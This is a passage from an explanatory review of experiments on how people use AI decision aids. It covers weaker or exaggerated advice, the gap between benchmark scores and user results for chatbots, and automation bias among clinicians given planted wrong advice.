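The exaggeration worked because the advice was more accurate than the participants. The advice was right between 78% and 90% of the time, while people in the first round were right between 64% and 73% of the time before they saw it. When advice is that much better, almost anything that makes people follow it more often will help, and the gains were largest in the two tasks with the most accurate advice. If an aid were less accurate than its users, exaggeration would usually do harm. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead people and say it is not ready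 for practical use. They did not test experts, or whether people would adapt to the exaggeration over time.

Giving people some control over an aid can also encourage them to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people chose an imperfect forecasting model more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can improve results even if the adjustments make those forecasts worse. In a hypothetical case, people's own forecasts have an average error of 20, and the model's have an average error of 10, which rises to 12 after people adjust them. If 30% of people use the model when they can't adjust it, and the rest rely on their own forecasts, the average error is 17. If allowing adjustments raises that share to 70%, the average error falls to 14.4.

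This too is only a partial case, because both groups have the same model and only the rules for using it differ. A less accurate model could beat a more accurate one this way if it allowed adjustments and the more accurate one did not, but a developer could allow them in the more accurate model too.

### Advice that looks right and advice that is right

Elmalech and colleagues did change the advice itself. They recruited 300 people online for two games. In each game, 50 people got no advice, 50 got the best advice and 50 got deliberately milder advice. One game was the company bidding game described earlier, in which a company is worth more to the buyer than to its owner. Each participant made ten offers, each with a different multiplier between 1 and 3. The best offer is 0 if the multiplier is below 2 and 100 if it is above 2, which most people find hard to believe.

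For multipliers above 2, 64% of offers were within 10 of the best one when people got the milder advice, compared with about 43% when they got the best advice. For multipliers below 2, the figures were 40% and 35%. Copying the milder advice did not always produce an offer within 10 of the best one. With a multiplier of 1.8, for example, the milder advice was to offer 25.6, which was too far away. Expected profits were also higher with the milder advice.

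In the other game, people estimated the probability that at least two students in a class share a birthday. For a class of 38 it is 86%, much higher than most people expect. The milder adviser understated the probability, especially for class sizes where it rises steeply. Depending on the class size, 28% to 38% of the people who were told the right answer were still off by more than 20 percentage points, compared with 16% to 32% of those who were given the understated figure.

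Milder advice may also have built trust in the bidding game. With multipliers of exactly 1 and 3, both advisers recommended the same offer, but people followed it more often when it came from the milder adviser. Elmalech and colleagues think these participants had come to trust their adviser in the other rounds, but they did not measure trust directly.

Elmalech and colleagues report significance tests that compare all three groups at once, so the results could be significant even if both kinds of advice were equally good and better than no advice. The five-point difference for multipliers below 2 is small for groups of this size. Participants also didn't see their results until the end, so they had little chance to discover that the strange-looking advice was right.

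In a larger experiment where people could see their results, the best advice produced the best results. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri had people manage a virtual kitchen, assigning workers to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few steps as possible. In the harder version, which had 1,011 players, the chef left after two rounds. The players then had four rounds with only a sous-chef and a server who cooked slowly. The fastest strategy takes 34 steps and requires the server to cook two of the four burgers.

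One group saw the tip "Server should cook twice", which an algorithm had found by comparing earlier players' moves with the best strategy. Another saw "Server should cook once", which earlier players had recommended most often. This human tip was much like Elmalech's milder advice, because it lay between what players now needed to do and what they had learned before the chef left, which was to keep the server away from cooking. Nobody was told where their tip came from, so any difference in adherence was due to its content.

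In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri report that 83% to 88% of players followed the human tip, depending on the round, while 24% to 48% followed the machine's. Yet the players given the machine's tip did significantly better. In the last round, they needed 37.1 steps on average, and 19% of them achieved the minimum of 34, compared with less than 1% in every other group.

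The human tip's high adherence was also misleading. Players who saw no tip had the server cook once about as often as those who saw it, so the tip mostly matched what people would have done anyway. Bastani and colleagues found that it still helped a little. A third tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", was correct but left players worse off than no tip. It concerned the end of the game, when it was too late to save much time, and did not address the bottleneck in cooking.

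Over the four rounds, players became about twice as likely to follow the machine's tip. Lee and Sinchaisri analysed comments from the 247 players who had received it, and found that many had ignored it at first because it looked wrong. Some tried it later, when their own approach had stalled. Others tried it once, got a worse result because they had not worked out how to fit it into their strategy, and stopped using it.

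The bidding game and the kitchen differ in many ways, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. But milder advice may have an advantage mainly when people cannot try the best advice and see how it turns out. A manager who plans similar shifts every week can do that, unlike someone deciding whether to have an operation.

### The recruiters and Collins's critique

Dell'Acqua tested the theory that people work harder with a weaker aid. He hired 181 professional recruiters, each of whom reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on their maths ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so every decision had a right answer. The recruiters practised on the first 12, with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

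Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to use no aid, an aid that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect aid, and told those with an aid how accurate it was. The results below exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check and adjust for differences between recruiters.

| Aid | Decisions that agreed with the aid | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1–10) |
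|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Perfect | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% aid spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% aid, and followed its recommendations much less often. This fits the theory, although they did not open significantly more of the information in each application. It is much less clear whether they also made better decisions.

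*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) points out that recruiters made about the same share of correct decisions with either aid, or with none. The weaker aid led the stronger one by one percentage point. Dell'Acqua's own test gives a p-value of 0.52, so if the two aids were equally helpful, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about half the time.

Collins also compares the recruiters with the aids alone. Recruiters who had the 75% aid did no better than the aid alone. Those who had the 85% aid overruled it so often, and so badly, that they were more than ten percentage points less accurate than the aid. He thinks the recruiters relied on the aids too little, and that an employer would do better to remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. The results with the perfect aid support his view. Its users had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases, but they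 still got 15% of their decisions wrong by overruling it.

The significant result comes from the confidence-weighted score. Recruiters rated their confidence in each decision on a five-point scale. A correct decision earned 6 to 10 points, rising with confidence, and a wrong one earned 1 to 5, falling with confidence. On this measure, the weaker aid's lead had a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments for experience and initial accuracy. A recruiter can improve this score without changing any decisions, by being more confident when right or less confident when wrong. That would be of little use to an employer who only sees whom the recruiter chose to interview.

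Collins understood that the study's preregistration, a plan filed before the data came in, had highlighted the confidence-weighted score. Dell'Acqua says he registered both measures. The plan was still under embargo, so Collins could not check.

Collins also objects that the instructions varied in more than the accuracy figure. They described the 85% aid as performing "very well", with "very pleased" developers and "a few" mistakes, and the 75% aid as performing "well", with "pleased" developers and "some" mistakes. Collins doubts that people react much to the difference between 75% and 85%, and suspects that any effect came from the wording. If so, an employer could describe the better aid more cautiously and get the extra attention without giving up any accuracy.

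The two aids may also have made different kinds of mistake, because they used different algorithms. Software engineers had built a set of algorithms for an earlier study. The stronger aid was the best of that set, and the weaker combined two middling ones. Dell'Acqua's figures for agreement and accuracy imply that recruiters accepted only about 5% of the weaker aid's wrong recommendations, but 48% of the stronger aid's.

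Extra effort alone seems unlikely to explain this, because the same recruiters rejected nearly a third of the weaker aid's correct recommendations, so they were not generally good at telling strong candidates from weak ones. A simpler explanation is that the weaker aid tended to make mistakes on candidates whom people found easy to judge. In that case, the result would have more to do with predictable errors than with inattention.

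Popular accounts have overstated the findings. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Recruiters with the 85% aid scored slightly higher than those without an aid on both measures, although the differences were not significant. HBS AI Institute, the Harvard centre where Dell'Acqua was a postdoctoral fellow, has continued to present the study to business leaders as foundational research.

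There seems to be no published replication. Collins expects the difference in accuracy would not replicate, because the treatment was weak and the p-value only just reached 0.05. He thinks the difference in time and effort is more likely to replicate. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people spend more time with an aid they believe is weaker, but poor evidence that their decisions improve as a result.

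### Trusting an aid that shares one's bias

None of these results shows that people should get the aid they trust most, and one experiment suggests that giving it to them could be a mistake. Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa, in *Effective but untrustworthy* (2025), showed 512 people in Japan images of invented cells made of dark and light tiles. A patient had a disease if more than half of the tiles were dark. Most participants overestimated the dark area, so they tended to diagnose the disease too readily. On average, they switched from "negative" to "positive" slightly below the correct threshold of 50%.

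Participants judged 82 images alone, then with an aid, then alone again. The aid classified an image as positive if more than 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% or 60% of its tiles were dark, depending on the group. The 40% and 45% aids therefore shared most participants' bias, the 50% aid made no errors, and the 55% and 60% aids had the opposite bias.

After the second set, participants rated how much they trusted the aid. The more readily they had diagnosed the disease when working alone, the more they trusted an aid that did the same, and the less they trusted one that leaned the other way. The correlations were between 0.41 and 0.51 in magnitude. People who diagnosed the disease too readily thus tended to trust aids that made their bias worse. With the 45% aid, the average participant's switching point moved down to 46.2%, and accuracy on difficult images fell from about 70% to 62%. With the 55% aid,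 which leaned the other way, the switching point moved up to 49.4%, almost exactly where it should be.

The opposing aid corrected the bias better than the error-free one, whose users switched at 48.0%. But this did not produce an inversion, since people were right on 75.7% of difficult images with the error-free aid and 73.8% with the 55% aid. The choice of difficult images also favoured aids that leaned towards "negative". Shirasuna and colleagues counted images as difficult if between 43% and 53% of their tiles were dark, and most of these were true negatives. The 55% aid called all the difficult images negative, so it was right about most of them without distinguishing positives from negatives.

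Once the aid was gone, people who had used the 55% aid were more accurate than those who had used the error-free one (72.3% versus 70.7%). This might mean that people learn something lasting from an opposing bias, but the difference is small, and the test came immediately after the aid's removal.

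## Do higher benchmark scores give users better results?

In the studies where a weaker aid did better, researchers had built or selected the aids to test that possibility. For someone choosing between real chatbots, the more relevant evidence comes from several studies that gave people language models of different strengths and compared the users' results with the models' own scores. The stronger model's lead usually shrank when people used it, and sometimes disappeared, but none of these studies found a weaker model that gave its users clearly better results.

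### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reported an especially large drop in performance between test and use. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios from a set of ten. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

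The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right action, alone |
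|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases. The control group did so in 47% of cases, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Users chose the right action in no more than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group's rate.

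Accuracy fell partly because the models were less likely to mention a relevant condition when a user described the case. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

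Second, users often left correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 39% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The models' scores when tested alone did little to predict which would help users most. GPT-4o chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but neither model's users did significantly better than the control group. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions alone, yet GPT-4o's users listed slightly more relevant conditions than Llama 3's. That difference is well within the margin of error, so it is not evidence that the lower-scoring model helped users more. Three models are also too few to estimate how well a model's accuracy alone predicts its users' accuracy in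 general.

The control group's result is closer to a case of a less accurate aid producing better outcomes, if a search engine counts as less accurate than a chatbot. But nobody measured how accurate search was on its own, and some people in the control group relied on what they already knew.

Other tests without real users did not predict the results either. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and these scores were largely uncorrelated with users' performance. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did, and did poorly on different scenarios.

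The data are from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. No one seems to have published a repeat with newer models and real users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a newer product, recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours for an evaluation in more than half of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failures result partly from how researchers set up the test, but its own study had no human participants. Newer models may be better at asking about symptoms that users haven't mentioned, but only a study with real users could show whether that is enough.

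Users with medical training have done much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* was a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), practising physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. This may be because people with training know which details to mention and which suggestions are implausible.

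### The same questions with and without users

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, compared two models more directly by turning benchmark questions into conversations. They took 396 questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Participants answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They were not told which model they had and could not copy and paste the question. Some had to answer each question themselves before using the chatbot. The table shows results for the others, who went straight to the chatbot.

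| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High school maths | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

The average gap between the models was 25 percentage points when they worked alone, but only 9 points when people used them and 5 points among people who answered first. The benchmark therefore greatly overstated GPT-4o's advantage, but it ranked the models correctly. GPT-4o's users were ahead in all five subjects. Among people who answered first, they were ahead in four and tied in elementary maths.

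The gap shrank partly because users made GPT-4o less accurate. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, its answer was wrong or unclear, often because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out something important. Llama's users had the same problem, but Llama also made more mistakes for them to correct, and users corrected its mistakes more often.

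A model's standalone accuracy also depends on the benchmark's answer format. GPT-4o got 99% of the elementary maths questions right when it could write freely, but only 74% when it had to reply with a single letter, as many public leaderboards require. On average, the single-letter scores differed from users' accuracy by 21 points, and the free-text scores by 10. Developers can therefore close part of the gap between benchmark scores and users' accuracy by making tests more realistic, without recruiting any users.

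Kong and colleagues used data from ChatBench to estimate how much weight people give a chatbot's advice. The estimates come from 315 of the main study's 643 participants. These 315 answered alone first and then got a definite recommendation. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, even though they gave the chatbot's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

This caution made GPT-4o's users less accurate. They were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the model alone. When they disagreed with it, they took its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the user's confidence and the model's record on that question. The rule would have chosen GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, users were right 79.5% of the time and the model alone 78.7%, a difference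 that could easily be due to chance. The same rule would have made Llama's users slightly less accurate, probably because they could read the model's reasoning, which the rule didn't use.

The weaker model could have produced better results only if people had used it much better than the stronger one. Kong and colleagues found that people treated the two models' advice in nearly the same way. GPT-4o's users gained about 8 points more than Llama's, and the difference in the models' capability explained almost all of that. Double counting shared evidence could not have reversed this result either. People gave the advice so little weight that a more capable model could harm them only if they shared more than 86% of the chatbot's evidence. The estimated overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama.

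But ChatBench could not show whether a less accurate model would produce better results because people used it more, since participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per question. Outside an experiment, people might use a faster or more familiar model more often. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) estimates from 667 ChatBench participants that GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, with overlapping margins of error. If these estimates are right, and the average gain stays the same whichever questions people choose to ask, they would need to consult Llama one and a half times as often as GPT-4o to benefit as much overall.

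Riedl and Weidmann also report that people with GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone, which seems to contradict the other two analyses. The benchmark's format probably explains this. The standalone scores they report, 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, match the averages from the single-letter test, in which the models answer without writing out their reasoning. The free-text averages are about 87% and 64%. People with GPT-4o averaged about 78%, so they were more accurate than the model only when it had to answer with a single letter.

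The choice of format may also affect the finding that people improved even on questions the model could not solve alone. If the single-letter test determined which questions those were, the model might have solved some of them in an ordinary conversation. Still, conversation seems to have some benefit that fixed advice lacks. In a second dataset, 1,621 people saw an AI system's advice and explanations but could not ask it anything. On every question the system got wrong, they did worse than people who had no advice.

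### Programming with better and worse models

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also found that benchmarks exaggerated the differences between models. The study gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. One group had no AI help. Everyone else used one of seven models, which either suggested code as the person typed or answered questions in a chat window.

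People without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those with CodeLlama-7b, the weakest model on benchmarks, took 10 seconds longer. Those with the larger CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less, and those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less. Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

Users did not save time in proportion to the models' benchmark scores. Among the chat models, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, and its users were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8% faster, and that difference could be due to chance.

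GPT-4o's users saved 60 seconds per task, less than GPT-3.5's users did, even though GPT-4o is the stronger model. This is weak evidence that the stronger model helped less, because the GPT-3.5 figure combines its chat and autocomplete versions, while GPT-4o had only a chat version. The difference between the two chat models was not significant. Mozannar and colleagues also added the GPT-4o group later, so they did not randomly assign participants between it and the other groups.

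Programmers' preferences were a worse guide to speed than the benchmark. They rated CodeLlama-34b as less helpful than CodeLlama-7b (3.3 out of 10 versus 4.2) and accepted fewer of its autocomplete suggestions (5% versus 9%), yet they worked faster with it. They complained that its suggestions were often irrelevant and its chat responses were slow. A company that chose between the two models by user ratings or acceptance rates would have picked the one that saved no time. This counts against the trust claim, although programmers might abandon a slow or irritating model if they were free to.

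### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, the largest body of evidence on people and AI systems working together. It is often cited as showing that the combination does worse than the better of the two working alone. All the experiments measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

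On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI system (g = 0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54).

The two figures in this split use different baselines, so they do not show whether people are more accurate with weaker aids or stronger ones. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used AI systems, each 73% accurate, for two tasks. People identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system's help. People identifying birds improved from 81% to 90%. The people judging reviews gained more from the help, 14 points compared with 9, but were still less accurate than the system alone, while those identifying birds with help were more accurate than either the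 system or people alone.

Across the full set of experiments, people gained more from using an AI system, compared with working alone, when the system was better at the task than they were (g = 0.74). This is evidence against a general rule that better aids make people do worse. A better aid could still do so in particular cases, because the result compares different experiments rather than two aids given to the same people.

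Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing people the AI system's confidence made no significant difference on average. This does not contradict Li and Steyvers's results, because the meta-analysis recorded only whether people saw a confidence level, not how informative it was.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. Their October 2026 update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). People also gained more from AI when it outperformed them. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few of the newer studies tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of just 30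 papers at each stage.

### Can people still improve on a stronger model?

As models improve, people have fewer errors to correct. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, understanding long documents and detecting deception. On the main test set, GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer from groups of three to five people.

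The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions. A perfect method of choosing between their answers would therefore have been right on only 77.8%. Xu and colleagues' basic method, which chose based on how confident each was, reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone. It gained so little partly because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

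People also saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions it was least confident about. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from accepting correct suggestions, and people did not improve significantly on questions the model got wrong.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from court work. American courts can issue a default judgment when someone sued over a debt does not respond, but they must first check that the claim meets certain legal requirements. The team built an assistant that assesses each requirement and links its reasons to quotes and tables in the case files, then randomly assigned 66 law students to review real cases from Los Angeles with or without it.

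Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without it and took about a quarter less time per requirement. Averaged over the seven requirements, they were right about 94% of the time, compared with 93% for the assistant alone and 88% for students without it. They were more accurate than either on six of the seven requirements, but their lead over the assistant alone was not statistically significant.

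The students still accepted some bad recommendations that they would probably have rejected without help, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The citations may have made this easier, since students could go straight to the relevant passage instead of searching through about 55 pages. Accuracy improved most on requirements that involved a lot of searching, such as finding the date of the last payment. The assistant alone did better on only one requirement, whether the amount requested matched the original complaint. Students were right about that requirement 91% of the time with the assistant's help and 90% without it.

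## What trust costs when the advice is wrong

A less accurate aid makes more mistakes, so the argument for using one often depends on the hope that its users will catch them. The law students who reviewed default judgments caught most of their assistant's errors. Researchers measure how often people catch errors by taking cases with known answers, planting wrong advice in some of them, and counting how many people follow it. They are looking for *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information.

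### Clinicians who received wrong advice

In 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that got error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

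That average covers all six cases. If the errors affected only the three altered ones, scores on those fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did may have been closer to 40 points. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

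Two studies of breast imaging compared clinicians with different amounts of experience. In the first, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the second, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented case reports and asked what should happen to each patient next. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was correct for some residents and wrong for others.

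| Clinicians | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram readers, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammogram readers, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammogram readers, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Residents, early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents, advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but it protected the advanced residents almost completely and the veteran mammogram readers only partly. This may be because the mammogram readers had just watched the system get ten cases right. It may also be because the wrong estimates shown to the residents were easy to spot, since they differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. The advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while the early-stage residents gave them 3.

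Neither study measured the clinicians without an aid. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers of brain scans both with and without one. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable. When an AI system falsely marked an aneurysm on the scans, that number fell to 7. It fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among the most experienced.

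The effect was much smaller among the dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Without advice, they were right 63% of the time. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 7. At those rates, an aid would have to be right about 70% of the time to avoid lowering their accuracy overall.

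Researchers also calculate automation bias in ways that make it look rarer than it is. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether a measurement was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But this mistake was possible only when the expert was right at first and the advice was wrong, and the 560 include all the other assessments too. It is more informative to compare the 38 mistakes with the 29 wrong answers that right advice corrected, which shows that switching answers did more harm than good.

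### Trusting advice less and still taking it

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations on 21 short cases, 11 of which came with deliberately wrong advice. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones and about 83.5% of the right ones. They made the correct choice 66% of the time, even though they learned after every case whether the advice had been right.

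This was a small pilot. The participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not check their credentials. They also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rates may be slightly higher.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals. Clinicians agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, but wrong advice still often lowered their accuracy. In most of the few studies that checked, clinicians with more favourable attitudes to AI accepted its recommendations more often. None of the 45 studies tested whether those clinicians also made better decisions, so the review doesn't show whether trust improves decisions.

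In an experiment with 2,784 people on a data-labelling task, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The experiment did not assign these attitudes, so other differences between participants could explain this result. People also corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort.

People may follow an aid's mistakes even on cases that they handle well alone. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated their concern about ten past intensive-care patients. They did 53% to 67% better with the AI system's best predictions than without help, but 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. The algorithm struggled with some routine cases that nurses found easy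 without help, and nurses who saw its predictions misjudged these cases too.

This finding counts against the idea that users will reject a weaker aid's errors if those errors are obvious to people, an idea that might explain the recruiters' results in Dell'Acqua's experiment. But the percentages describe only the best and worst of ten cases, so they don't show whether the system helped or harmed on average. Morey and colleagues also developed the testing method they used, Joint Activity Testing, and recommend it to organisations.

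In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human colleague, so some of this deference has little to do with AI. Physicians with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with it.

### Whether explanations help

Explaining an aid's advice might help users spot its mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more harmful because they persuaded clinicians to accept it.

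The form of the explanation seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 difficult cases, alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. They left the model's natural errors in place. The ranges in the table reflect whether the model's explanation was right or wrong.

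| Output | Model alone | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed | Radiologists' gain over no aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Five ranked diagnoses, briefly justified | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, yet radiologists rated the three outputs as about equally helpful.

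Some of the gain may have come from better answers rather than better explanations, because the model was also most accurate when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that all three versions got right or all three got wrong, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The three versions also rank in the same order by accuracy as by how much they helped the radiologists, so the study doesn't show a less accurate version helping more.

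Citations can make people more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* tested a system that cites medical literature on 46 dermatology physicians, again with the model's natural errors. For each answer, the physicians said whether the citations supported it. When they had been wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they saw a supporting citation and 34% of the time if they did not. When they had been right and the system was wrong, they abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases with a supporting citation and 2 of 25 without one.

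The citations were still useful overall. When most of the physicians who checked an answer saw support for it in the citations, the system was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. The citations therefore worked much like an informative confidence score, but physicians had little protection when that signal was wrong. The physicians were not randomly assigned to see supporting or non-supporting citations, so some may have judged a citation supportive because they already found the answer convincing.

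Other experiments give little reason to expect explanations to prevent over-reliance. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations made 111 medical students less accurate, while correct explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than no explanation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model. Explanations may also add little to an ordinary aid. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reports that 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction were also highlighted, but that further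 increase was not significant.

### Planted errors and real ones

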